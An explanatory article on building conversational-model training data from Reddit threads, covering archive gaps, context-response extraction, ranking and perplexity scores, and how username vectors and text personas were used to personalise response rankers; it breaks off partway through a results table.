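# Reddit Data for Training Conversational Models: Scale, Usernames as Labels, and Data Quality

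## How Reddit threads become training examples

A conversational model is a program that reads a message and replies to it as a person might. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large number of real exchanges until it predicts the replies well. Since the mid-2010s, many developers have taken those exchanges from Reddit, an American website where people discuss links and questions in public. Google researchers trained a model on Reddit comments in 2016, Microsoft followed in 2019, and Facebook and NVIDIA in 2020. Reddit comments are plentiful, and each one records which message it answers and which account wrote it.

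Reddit appeals to researchers largely because large conversational datasets are scarce. The Google paper *Conversational Contextual Cues* (Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues, 2016) cited a survey of 56 dialogue datasets, of which only nine held more than 100,000 conversations and only one held more than five million. Twitter had the volume, but it limited the length of messages. Datasets written by paid writers are far smaller. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MultiWOZ, a standard collection of task dialogues with 115,424 turns, while its own Reddit dataset started from 3.7 billion comments.

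### What a Reddit record holds

A registered user submits a post, which has a title and either a link or text, to a subreddit, a topic forum with a name in the form r/movies. Other users vote the post up or down and comment on it and on each other's comments. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) describes the result as a rooted tree. The post is the root, and each comment is a node connected to its parent, the post or comment it answers. A comment has exactly one parent and can have any number of replies. A comment's score, or karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

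Each comment in the data files is one line of named fields, which *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) lists. The fields that matter for training are the comment's own identifier, the author's account name, the subreddit, the text, the score, and the identifier of the parent. The parent identifier lets a program rebuild the whole comment tree. The score is approximate because Reddit deliberately blurs the true number to hinder spam bots.

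Reddit comments come with an account name, which most text from the web lacks. Users must register a unique username to comment, so a program can collect everything an account has written across all subreddits by matching that name. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a study of how users correct misunderstandings, notes that users generally pick names that do not identify them and that site rules forbid posting information that identifies people. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) found that 20% of users wrote 84% of the comments in 2021 data, while about half of all users wrote a single comment in a month. Grouping comments by username therefore yields a lot of text for a few accounts and very little for most.

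Reddit uses two markers, "[deleted]" and "[removed]", in place of missing usernames and text. When a user deletes an account, the author name on its comments becomes "[deleted]", though the text can survive. Medvedev and colleagues cite an estimate that this affects around 25% of the data. Where the text itself is missing, "[deleted]" means that the user took the comment down and "[removed]" means that a moderator did, although it is unclear how consistently Reddit applied these markers in its early years. Developers usually discard comments with missing text. *The Branch Not Taken* (2024), which trains a model to predict who is replying to whom, drops both kinds as uninformative. However, the replies to these comments stay in the tree without the message they answered.

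### The archives and their gaps

Most researchers did not collect their Reddit data themselves. On July 2, 2015, the data scientist Jason Baumgartner published about 1.7 billion Reddit comments, 250 gigabytes compressed, and advertised them as every publicly available comment. Reddit numbers its comments in sequence, and *Caveat emptor, computational social science* (Gaffney and Matias, 2018) explains that his software requested them in batches of 100 consecutive numbers and stored whatever came back. Dialogue researchers were using the data within months. *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2015) used the dataset's r/movies discussions to test whether a model could predict the next reply.

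Baumgartner's project grew into Pushshift, an archive with monthly files and a search service. As described in 2020, it contained 651,778,198 posts and 5,601,331,385 comments in 2,888,885 subreddits, from June 2005 to April 2019. Most Reddit training sets of the following years come from these files. Reddit has since closed the public access Pushshift used to gather them, but copies still circulate. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026) used Reddit data from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers, with no licence specified.

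The archive was missing some comments and posts. Gaffney and Matias noticed that some subreddits seemed to have comments before they had any posts, which Reddit's design makes impossible. They then looked for gaps in the numbering of comments and posts. Up to February 2016, they counted 943,755 possibly missing comments (0.043% of the total) and 1,539,583 possibly missing posts (0.65%). By June 2017, the counts had reached about 36 million comments and 28 million posts. Medvedev and colleagues caution that the website may skip a number without any comment being lost, and private subreddits also leave gaps. But at least 101,257 of the missing comment numbers belonged to comments that existed. Baumgartner later filled in what he could.

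These small percentages matter much more for some uses than for others because the gaps are clustered. Gaffney and Matias found 78 subreddits missing at least a fifth of their comments. They rate the risk highest for studies of individual users' histories and of networks of who talks to whom, moderate for studies that count activity, and minimal for machine learning that makes no claims about Reddit's population. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* is a typical high-risk study because it follows users' posts from before and after they report a diagnosis, and it lists the gaps among its limitations.

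Training on usernames falls between these categories because it is machine learning that uses user histories. The accounts that supply the most text are also the most likely to have missing comments. In a sample of 7,400 accounts, the average risk of missing at least one comment was about 4%, and roughly 2% of accounts had a risk of 50% or more. Still, a model that learns a writer's habits from several hundred comments loses very little when one is missing. The gaps would be a serious problem only for someone trying to establish that an account had never written something.

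### One small tree, worked by hand

Suppose an account named tern posts the title "What should I cook first in a new iron pan?" in a cooking subreddit. An account named oak writes comment A, "Bacon, the fat seasons it." In reply to A, fern writes comment B, "Doesn't it stick?", and moss writes comment C, "Cornbread is better." Then oak replies to B with comment D, "Only if you rush it."

The commonest way to turn this into training data makes one example from each comment. The comment is the response, and everything on the line above it, back to the title, is the context. The tree yields four context-response pairs:

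| Context | Response |
|---|---|
| title | A |
| title, A | B |
| title, A | C |
| title, A, B | D |

D's context leaves out C, since D answers B and oak may never have seen C. Al-Rfou and colleagues built their examples this way, with the title as the root of the tree. Henderson and colleagues describe the context as a path of comments only, so A has nothing above it and three pairs remain. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020) trained Google's chatbot Meena on message trees from social media and kept at most seven earlier turns as context.

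Henderson and colleagues got 727 million pairs from 3.68 billion comments, about one for every five, largely because they accepted only messages of 9 to 128 characters. They also put each whole thread in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model could train on one pair and be tested on another from the same thread, with the same title and earlier comment in both.

Another method cuts the tree into complete conversations, from the title down to each comment that nobody answered. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2019), which describes Microsoft's model of the same name, uses every root-to-leaf path as one training instance. The small tree has two: title–A–B–D and title–A–C. A model trained to predict every message after the title predicts A twice and the other comments once each, so four comments produce five predictions. The imbalance can be much larger in a real thread, where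 a comment with fifty unanswered replies below it is predicted fifty times.

Researchers handle the overlap between paths in several ways. *MultiTalk* (2021), whose dialogue trees branch heavily, keeps all the paths but counts the model's errors only on the last message of each, which again gives the four pairs in the table. *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling* (Boyd, Puri and colleagues, 2020) lets a new path share at most two turns with those already extracted. It also requires at least five turns, which would exclude the iron-pan thread. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset for studying toxic comments in context, cuts each tree into chains that have no comment in common and drops any chain of fewer than three comments. In the iron-pan thread, it would keep A–B–D and drop C.

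The crudest solution is to keep one path per thread. For *OPT*, a family of general-purpose language models from Meta, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which shrank their Reddit corpus by about 66%. Each thread becomes a single document with no repetition. In the small tree, this method drops C, which is one of the four comments and the only sign in the data that A had more than one good answer.

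### Ranking, generating, and the two usual scores

A ranking model, also called a retrieval model, chooses a reply from a list of existing ones. Al-Rfou and colleagues trained theirs on the true pairs and an equal number of false ones, in which a random Reddit comment replaced the real response. The network learned to give true pairs a high probability, and at test time it scored each candidate by that probability. A generating model writes the reply itself, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it can produce a sentence that is not in its training data. A ranking model gives only replies that a person once wrote. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) note in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the Facebook paper on BlenderBot, that a ranking model's replies tend to use more vivid language than a generating model's most likely output.

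Top-1 accuracy is the usual score for ranking. The tester mixes the true reply with other replies drawn at random and counts how often the model ranks the true one first. For example, the context might be "title, A", with B as the true reply and three random comments as the other candidates. If the model gives B 0.7 and the others 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it is correct. If it is correct in three contexts out of five, its top-1 accuracy is 60%. Guessing among four candidates would score 25%, so interpreting the score requires knowing the number of candidates. Henderson and colleagues use 100 candidates, where guessing scores 1%. On their Reddit test, a simple keyword-matching method reached 26.7%, and a neural network trained on the full set reached 61.3%. *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* ranked the true reply among 10,001 candidates, which is much harder.

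Generating models usually get a perplexity score, which measures how badly a model predicts real text that it did not train on. For a reply of T tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid \text{context}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Say the reply has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score one.

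Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how the software cuts text into tokens. If a reply is two words long and the model gives each word a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16. If the software cuts each word into two pieces and the model gives each piece a probability of 1/4, the reply is equally probable, but the perplexity is 4. Roller and colleagues warn against comparing their smallest model's perplexity of 25.6 with the 13.3 and 12.2 of their larger models, because the larger models use a different vocabulary.

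It is less settled how well low perplexity predicts good conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues compared many versions of Meena and found that perplexity tracked human ratings closely (R² = 0.93 when people chatted freely with the model), but the versions shared one dataset and one method of choosing words. Roller and colleagues found that two models with the same perplexity can give vastly different results when they choose words differently, for instance when only one has a minimum reply length. Perplexity is a reasonable guide for improving one system but a poor one for choosing between systems.

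### Many speakers, many good replies

Reddit threads differ from the conversations that a chatbot will have. Roller and colleagues describe their Reddit data as "group discussions, rather than direct two-way conversational data". In the small tree, three people wrote the path title–A–B–D: tern asked, oak answered, fern raised a doubt and oak replied to fern. A model trained on this path as a two-person chat will treat fern's doubt as tern's next remark. Over millions of threads, the training data will contain speakers who seem to change opinions, profession and home town from one message to the next, without the other speaker reacting.

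Usernames show who wrote each message, so they can be used to label speakers. *Can Unsupervised Knowledge Transfer from Social Discussions Help Argument Mining?* (2022) puts a numbered marker before each message in a reply path, with one number per user. Boyd and colleagues pick one speaker to imitate and mark every token as that speaker's or someone else's, which works for any number of participants.

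The other difference is that most messages have many acceptable replies. This is not unique to Reddit, but Reddit makes it visible. Zhang and colleagues call it the one-to-many problem in the DialoGPT paper and illustrate it with the sentence "I would like to report a break-in." A police operator could ask for the address, ask whether the intruder is still there, or say that a car is on its way. A message has far more acceptable replies than a sentence has correct translations, and the data contains only the replies that somebody posted. Al-Rfou and colleagues acknowledge that even the several replies under a popular comment by no means cover all the reasonable ones.

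A message can have many good replies, which is a problem for both scores. In a ranking test, some of the random "wrong" candidates may be good too. Al-Rfou and colleagues counted "Thanks!" 52,259 times among the comments of 2014, and it would be a suitable reply to many messages. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that their 99 random candidates are not guaranteed to be bad replies, but defend the measure because earlier work found that it agreed with users' judgements of quality. Perplexity has a floor for the same reason. If half of all readers would answer A with B and the other half with C, the best possible model gives each a probability of one half, and more data cannot improve on that.

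The problem also lets a model outscore real people. Zhang and colleagues tested DialoGPT on Reddit threads in which one message had six or more replies. Five replies served as reference answers, and a sixth represented human performance. They scored the model's replies and the human ones by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the references. On sequences of up to four words, the best version of DialoGPT got 6.05% and the human replies got 3.13%. Training pushes the model towards the likeliest reply, which lies near the middle of the possible replies and so overlaps a little with each, whereas a real person says one particular thing. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the model talks better than people.

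## Google's 2016 response ranker: usernames as labels

When a message has many good replies, it helps to know who is answering. A keen baker and a steak lover would answer tern's question about the iron pan differently, and a model without information about the writer can only favour what most people would write. Usernames supply some of that information, and Google researchers used Reddit's for this purpose in the 2016 response ranker that Al-Rfou and colleagues describe. A Microsoft team had tried the idea on Twitter earlier that year.

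### Speaker vectors on Twitter

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues wanted to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves. When they asked an ordinary model trained on 25 million Twitter snippets where it lived, its answer was Los Angeles, Madrid or England, depending on how they phrased the question. Such a model picks the most likely reply to each question separately, and those replies come from different people.

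Their remedy gives each speaker a vector, a list of numbers that the network receives with every word it generates. Training adjusts these numbers whenever the network predicts that speaker's words badly. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) compares this to the way word vectors are learned. Nobody has to label a speaker's age or country. Speakers who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can apply one speaker's answers to another. If two speakers both sound British and one has mentioned living in the UK, the model becomes more likely to answer that the other lives there too.

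Li and colleagues trained on 74,003 Twitter users with about 92 conversational turns each, and perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2. Human judges also compared how the models with and without speaker vectors answered pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city a speaker lives in. Excluding ties, they judged the model with speaker vectors at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. One simulated speaker came from England, lived in London and had studied business. Another lived in Jakarta but came from England, and gave business as a major and psychology as a college subject. The team called the gains "not spectacular".

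### From 2.1 billion comments to 550 million examples

Ninety-odd turns give a model little to learn about a person, and Reddit's heavy users have written far more. Al-Rfou and colleagues started with 2.1 billion comments from 2007 to 2015, under 133 million posts in 326,000 subreddits, and discarded nearly three quarters of the comments. They excluded posts with more than 1,000 comments, mostly "megathreads", because these took too long to process. They also removed comments that answered an empty or missing message, and comments whose author had deleted the profile or was not among the 400,000 most active accounts.

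That left 550 million true context-response pairs, with replies from 400,000 accounts. The average account supplied 1,375 replies, about fifteen times the number of turns Li and colleagues had per speaker, and the least active had written 922 comments. Comments by users who wrote less could still serve as messages to answer, but every true reply in training and testing came from a heavy user, so the results don't show how well the ranker would predict anyone else's replies.

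### How the ranker scores a reply

The ranker represents text very simply. An n-gram here is a single word or a pair of neighbouring words. The 200,000 commonest words and the 200,000 commonest pairs each get a vector of 300 numbers, and a message is the average of the vectors of its n-grams. For a run of messages from M₁ to Mₖ, the formula is

$$\psi(M_1,\dots,M_k)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{g\,\in\,\mathrm{ngrams}(M_j)}\phi(g)$$

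where φ(g) is the vector of the n-gram g, and L is the total number of n-grams in all the messages. Suppose that the vectors had two numbers instead of 300 and that the message is "Why not?" If "why" has the vector (1, 0), "not" has (0, 1) and the pair "why not" has (2, 2), the message's vector is (1, 1). Averaging loses most of the word order, although the pairs keep some of it. Al-Rfou and colleagues accepted the loss because averaging is fast enough for a dataset as large as Reddit.

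Each of the 400,000 accounts also gets a vector of 300 numbers. That makes 120 million numbers for the users, as many as for the 400,000 n-grams. In the simpler version of the ranker, the layers that combine these vectors have fewer than a million weights, so almost the whole model consists of two tables, one for n-grams and one for usernames.

Every example has four parts. When oak answers fern in the iron-pan thread, the reply is "Only if you rush it", the input message is "Doesn't it stick?", the context is the title and the bacon comment, and the author is oak. The simpler ranker joins the four vectors into a row of 1,200 numbers and passes them through three layers of 500, 300 and 100 units. A logistic classifier then turns the last layer into the probability that the reply is the real one:

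$$\Pr(R \mid I, C, A)\approx\sigma(Wh+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

R is the reply, I is the input message, C is the context and A is the author. h is the vector of 100 numbers in the last layer, and W and b are weights learned in training. The probability is 0.88 if Wh + b is 2, and 0.12 if it is −2.

The training data pairs each real example with a false one that has a random reply. One pass over the data covered about a billion examples, including the false ones, and took several weeks on five GPUs.

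The context and the author can help clarify an ambiguous message. Al-Rfou and colleagues give the example "Are you going to watch the bulls?" After the context "I live in a village", their ranker scored a reply about visiting the farm at 98.35 and one about watching on TV at 94.24. The Bulls are Chicago's basketball team, and after "I live in Chicago" the TV reply scored higher, 95.35 to 93.91.

### Four losses instead of one

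The simpler design has a weakness. The message and context are often enough to tell a real reply from a random one, so the network gains little from the username, and the user vectors improve slowly. Al-Rfou and colleagues therefore built a second version with three smaller networks, each of which judges the reply from one clue alone: the input message, the context or the author. A fourth network takes the last hidden layers of these three and makes the final judgement. Training minimises the sum of all four errors, or losses:

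$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{message}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{context}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{author}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$$

The ranking uses only the fourth network's probability. The author network must distinguish oak's real replies from random comments using only oak's vector, which forces that vector to become informative by itself.

The test used 10,000 comments from outside the training data. The ranker had to find each one among 99 random comments. These are the top-1 accuracies, in per cent:

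| Information given to the ranker | Single-loss | Multi-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input message | 47.92 | 49.16 |
| Message and context | 51.70 | 55.52 |
| Message and author | 53.03 | 60.53 |
| Message, context and author | 55.91 | 63.53 |

With 10,000 test cases, the sampling error is about one point either way, so the gains from the username are too large to be due to chance. In the multi-loss model, the username adds 11.4 points over the message alone, and the context adds 6.4. Both together add 14.4, less than the sum of the separate gains, so the username and the context partly supply the same information. In the single-loss model, the username adds only 5.1 points, less than half its gain in the multi-loss model.

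Nearly all the benefit of context came from the message just before the input message, which raised accuracy from 49.16% to 55.97%. With up to five earlier messages, accuracy was 56.39%, and with up to 25 it was 55.52%. Al-Rfou and colleagues suggest that averaging many messages blurs them. They also point out that more than 90% of Reddit comments sit fewer than six levels deep, so few examples have a long context.

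### What a billion examples bought

Al-Rfou and colleagues also trained the multi-loss model on datasets of different sizes, each an order of magnitude larger than the last. The classifier got better at telling real replies from random ones as the dataset grew. Its accuracy on that task correlated closely with top-1 accuracy (correlations of 0.94 to 0.99), so they expected still larger datasets to improve the ranking further. They concluded that their models would have performed poorly with the much smaller datasets available before. These results are good evidence that more data helped this ranker, but they come from a single design that averages word vectors and only has to reject random replies, so they do not show how much data a different kind of model would need.

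User vectors needed especially large amounts of data. The author network began to influence the predictions only after more than 100 million examples, or about 250 for each of the 400,000 accounts, half of them with the account's real comments. Al-Rfou and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a few common words appear throughout the data, so their vectors settle quickly, while no small group of authors accounts for most of the examples. The other is that user vectors depend on the vectors of the words that users write, so they cannot settle while the word vectors are still changing.

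The first explanation is consistent with Machado and colleagues' finding that a fifth of users write most of the comments. About ten million accounts comment on Reddit in a month, so a fifth of them is still about two million.

If the Google team had stopped at ten million examples, they would probably have concluded that usernames were useless. But the amount of text per account may matter more than the total. Li and colleagues improved on their baseline with far fewer speakers and about 92 turns from each, close to the 125 real comments per account at which Google's user vectors began to help.

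### Personality or favourite subreddit?

Al-Rfou and colleagues suggest that an author's vector could hold interests, opinions, demographics, writing style and personality traits. Their experiment cannot separate these because the wrong replies, in both training and testing, come from all of Reddit. Suppose that oak writes almost entirely in cooking subreddits. Perhaps two or three of 100 candidates mention food, and a vector that encodes only "cooking" would be enough to pick them out, without any information about oak's personality or writing style. User vectors may therefore largely encode favourite subreddits, but this is an inference from the design, which Al-Rfou and colleagues did not test.

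The message and context also indicate the topic, which limits how much a user's favourite subreddit could add. But many Reddit messages are very short, and a message like "Why?" doesn't indicate the topic. The ranker also never received the subreddit's name, so a user vector could have substituted for it.

Other research on Reddit makes this more plausible. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023) represents the 10,006 largest subreddits as vectors based only on who comments in them. These vectors can still place a subreddit on scales such as political left to right. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) builds similar vectors from 12.2 million active users. If lists of commenters are enough to map subreddits, users' choices of subreddit must follow strong patterns, and training could easily store those patterns in a user vector.

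Some later researchers kept the two kinds of information apart or acknowledged that they may have mixed them. *How Well Do You Know Your Audience?* (2021) gives each Reddit user one vector for the subreddits they have posted in and another for the text of their comments. *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (2020) learned separate word vectors for each of 100 very active users, whose posts came from 3,600 subreddits. It notes that these vectors may capture both topic and style, and leaves a comparison with subreddits to future work.

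In *Author2Vec*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise which of 10,000 Reddit users wrote a text. The resulting user vectors predicted depression and personality type better than older methods did. The vectors evidently contained some information about the person, although the topics people choose to write about are also clues to depression and personality type.

A fairer test would make the ranker choose between replies on the same topic. Qian, Dou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Implicit User Profiles for Personalized Retrieval-Based Chatbot*, ran such a test with 280,642 Reddit users. Each list of ten candidates had the user's own reply, about three replies by other people to the same post, and about six that a search engine had found relevant. They measured how often a model ranked the user's own reply above the others under that post. The best model without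 any personal information scored 61.6%, which was probably raised in part by posts that had few other replies. Their model, which reads the user's earlier comments, scored 70.6%.

The nine-point gap suggests that Reddit comments carry personal information beyond the topic of the thread. It doesn't show whether Google's vectors captured that information, because the model of Qian and colleagues works from the text of past comments and has no learned vector for each username. Nobody appears to have rerun the Google ranker with wrong replies from the same subreddit. Facebook researchers later included a control with random sentences in their work on Reddit personas, and *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) tries to separate style from topic directly.

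### New, rare, shared and abandoned accounts

An account that is not in the table has no vector. Al-Rfou and colleagues did not test their ranker on new users, but they proposed giving each one a random vector and refining it as the conversation went on, with the rest of the model frozen. This might take fewer comments than the original training did, because the word vectors would already be stable. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) instead gives an unknown user a generic vector that captures what all the training users have in common. This is safer because the first replies are impersonal rather than shaped by random numbers.

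Most accounts write far too little to enter the table. Thukral, Meisheri and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing behavioral trends in community driven discussion platforms like Reddit*, counted 613 million comments between August 2014 and July 2015, an average of 65.4 per author. That implies more than nine million authors in a year, so Google's 400,000 accounts would be about 4% of them. A lower threshold would admit more accounts, but with very little text for each. *Tartan* (2018) describes a chatbot for open-ended conversation whose developers tried learning user vectors from short dialogues between paid writers. The model matched fewer than 10% of utterances to the right user. The developers blamed the small number of utterances per person and removed the vectors.

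Choosing the most active accounts also favours bots. In counts by Thukral and colleagues, AutoModerator, Reddit's official bot, is an extreme outlier. They also found 387,845 posts where the poster added a comment of more than 100 characters within six seconds, faster than anyone can type. The Google paper mentions no filter for bots. If a bot repeats itself, its replies are easy to predict from its username, so any such bots in the test would have raised the apparent value of user vectors.

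A username identifies an account, and the data doesn't show how many people use it. Two people who share an account get one vector that mixes their habits. One person with three accounts gets three vectors, each learned from only part of that person's comments. If someone abandons an account and starts another, the old vector stays in the table and the new account starts without that history.

Even when one person has one account, a single vector summarizes up to eight years of comments, so those the person wrote as a student in 2008 count as much as those they wrote as a parent in 2015. Comments from deleted accounts have no username, so they cannot contribute to any vector. In the year that Thukral and colleagues studied, 19.56% of posts had deleted authors, up from 16.87% in 2008.

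### User vectors in 2025 and 2026

According to *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), author IDs still appeared to be the most common way to personalise language models, but some researchers already preferred to give the model a user's earlier comments. *One Chatbot Per Person* (Ma, Dou and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on 315,340 Reddit users. On BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, a model without personalisation scored 1.819, a model with user vectors scored 2.642, and the paper's own model, which reads the user's past exchanges, scored 6.858.

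The comparison put user vectors at a disadvantage. The dataset had about 77 comments per account, compared with 1,375 in Google's, and the history model could copy words from a user's past comments, which helps on a word-overlap score. Still, a model that reads past comments can work for accounts that were not in its training data.

By 2025, the usual approach combined the two ideas. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods in which a second network, the encoder, turns a user's data into a soft prompt, a few vectors that the language model processes like words placed before the text. This removes the table of usernames, and a new user needs only some data for the encoder to use. The vectors must be compatible with the language model's word vectors, so *UQABench* (2025), a benchmark for this approach, uses an adapter, a small network that converts them. *Latent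 Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) encodes both the user's history and how the user differs from others.

Work from 2026 further reduces the work needed to add each new user. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, infer a user's vector z from as little as one past interaction, with no training for that user. The vector sets the strength of each direction in a small change to the model's weights, B diag(z) A, where the matrices A and B are the same for everyone. Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, store a user's history as several vectors, and the current input determines how the model combines them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) still calls user-specific representations the most direct approach, and notes that a system can update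 them as preferences change.

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) also trains a vector for each person in the training data by gradient descent, as Google did. Each vector has 128 numbers, and the language model stays frozen. An encoder learns to predict these vectors from a person's posts. For a new person, the encoder makes a first guess, and 60 training steps on that person's posts improve it in about 30 seconds. Al-Rfou and colleagues proposed nearly the same method for new users, but starting from random numbers.

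Cho and Cheong tested the method on 360 people from outside the training data. They had the model answer interview questions as each person, then tried to predict that person's documented personality from the answers. For Myers-Briggs types, a popular but weakly supported classification, the score was 0.782 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score dropped to 0.468 with another person's vector, so using the right vector mattered. Results on the Big Five traits, which have better scientific support, were weak for every method. Among the Reddit users, the correlation between predicted and documented traits stayed below 0.21.

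Giving the model the wrong person's vector does not rule out an effect of topic, since two random people usually write about different things. Cho and Cheong acknowledge that their personality scores may partly reflect topic or vocabulary. They did not release the vectors of real people because someone could use them to impersonate or profile a person without consent.

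## Facebook's five million personas, taken from users' own sentences

Google's ranker stored a vector of 300 numbers for each account. Nobody can read such a vector, so a developer who wanted the model to answer as a nurse from Leeds could not write that into it. *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues, 2018) replaced the numbers with text. The paper's model, built at Facebook, received a persona of up to 100 sentences that the user had written on Reddit and used it to choose that user's next reply. Most people could edit such a persona, since it consists of short sentences.

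### The crowdworkers' version

The idea came from a smaller Facebook dataset called PERSONA-CHAT. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian". They then paired up workers, gave each one a character to play, and asked them to get to know each other. This produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 messages.

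The test asks a model to find the true reply among 20 candidates. Players tend to repeat the words of their persona, which makes the true reply easy to spot, so a second group of workers reworded the personas. For example, "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". Simple keyword matching found the true reply 41.0% of the time with the original personas, 20.7% with the reworded ones, and 21.4% with no persona. The best trained model reached 35.4% with the reworded personas.

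Zhang and colleagues concluded that personas did not make their chatbot more engaging, although Mazaré and colleagues cite the work as evidence that they do. In conversations with people, Zhang and colleagues' best ranking model scored 3.88 out of 5 for engagingness without a persona and 3.50 with one. Its consistency score rose only from 3.36 to 3.44 with a persona, too little to mean much with 100 dialogues per model. The clearest effect was on how often people could pick the model's persona out of two options, which was 81% of the time with a persona and 59% without one.

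PERSONA-CHAT has only about a thousand personas, all invented. On Reddit, millions of real people had described themselves unprompted.

### Four rules for a persona sentence

Mazaré and colleagues used the 2015 release of 1.7 billion comments. They gathered everything an account had written, split it into sentences, and kept a sentence if it met four conditions:

- it has between 4 and 20 words or punctuation marks;
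- it contains "I" or "my";
- it contains a verb;
- it contains a noun, a pronoun or an adjective.

If more sentences qualified than the persona could hold, they chose among them at random. The fourth rule excludes almost nothing, because "I" is a pronoun. "I like sport", which the paper gives as a sample persona sentence, has three words and meets the minimum length only if a full stop follows it.

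Here is what the rules would do with six sentences. The last one comes from the paper and the others are invented.

| Sentence | Result | Does it describe the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| "I bake bread every Sunday." | kept | yes |
| "I knit." | dropped, too short | yes |
| "Nobody in this house eats meat." | dropped, no "I" or "my" | yes |
| "I agree with you completely." | kept | no |
| "If I were rich I would hire a cook." | kept | no, it is hypothetical |
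| "I am feeling happy today." | kept | only for that day |

Mazaré and colleagues acknowledge the last kind of error and note that a single user may write contradictory statements. The rules also ignore dates, so one persona can contain "I live with my parents" from 2008 and "My wife and I just bought a house" from 2014, and the model receives both as equally true.

The rules produced personas for 4.6 million of the dataset's 13.2 million users, or about 35%. The other users wrote very little. Between 97% and 99.4% of the training examples had a persona, depending on how the sentences were chosen. Google's table covered less than a tenth as many users. A text persona adds no per-user weights, so even someone with a few qualifying sentences can have one.

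### How the model uses the sentences

The Facebook model is a ranker, like Google's. Each example consists of two successive comments, with the first as the context and the second as the reply. The persona enters through a memory network, a design that compares the input with a list of stored items and draws most heavily on the closest ones. One part of the network turns the context into a vector q, and another turns each persona sentence into a vector pᵢ. Zhang and colleagues give the formula that combines them:

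$$q^{+}=q+\sum_i s_i\,p_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j)}}$$

Here sim measures how similar two vectors are, and the weights sᵢ add up to one. Suppose oak's persona has two sentences, "I bake bread every Sunday" with the vector (1, 0) and "I own two cats" with (0, 1). Someone asks a question about loaves, which has the vector (1, 0). The similarities are 1 and 0, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and q⁺ is (1.73, 0.27). The model scores each candidate reply by taking the dot product of its vector and q⁺. A reply about baking at (1, 0) scores 1.73, and a reply about cats at (0, 1) scores 0.27.

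The training method also differs from Google's, which paired every real reply with one random false one. Mazaré and colleagues processed 512 examples at a time and used the other 511 replies in the batch as the false candidates for each example. For an example with the true reply r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\,q^{+}\cdot r}}{\sum_{k=1}^{512}e^{\,q^{+}\cdot r_k}}$$

where r₁ to r₅₁₂ are all the replies in the batch. The network has to compute those vectors anyway, so the extra false candidates cost almost nothing. One pass over the data took about three days on eight GPUs.

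Mazaré and colleagues tried three ways of encoding the context and the replies. These are the top-1 accuracies among 100 candidates, in per cent:

| Encoder | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| LSTM (reads words in sequence) | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Transformer (relates every word to every other) | 69.1 | 74.4 |

The persona helped every encoder, and the best one most. The bag-of-words version, which is closest to Google's ranker, gained 2.2 points, compared with the 11.4 points Google gained from usernames. These gains are hard to compare because Google tested only heavy users, whereas Facebook included people with very little text.

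The paper also shows a few selected replies. When asked where it comes from, the model with the persona "I was born in London" chose "I'm from London, studying in Scotland", although the persona does not mention Scotland. With the persona "I am a doctor", the model chose a reply saying it was a sleep and respiratory therapist. Because a ranker reuses real people's replies, its answers can include facts about the original writers.

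### The random-sentence control

A persona gives the model more text as well as information about the user, so the gain could have come from the text alone. Mazaré and colleagues tested this by filling personas with random sentences, some from the same user and some from anyone in the dataset. These are the Transformer's results:

| Persona | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.1 |
| 20 sentences chosen by the rules | 71.3 |
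| 20 sentences chosen by the rules and a classifier | 70.7 |
| 100 sentences chosen by the rules | 74.4 |
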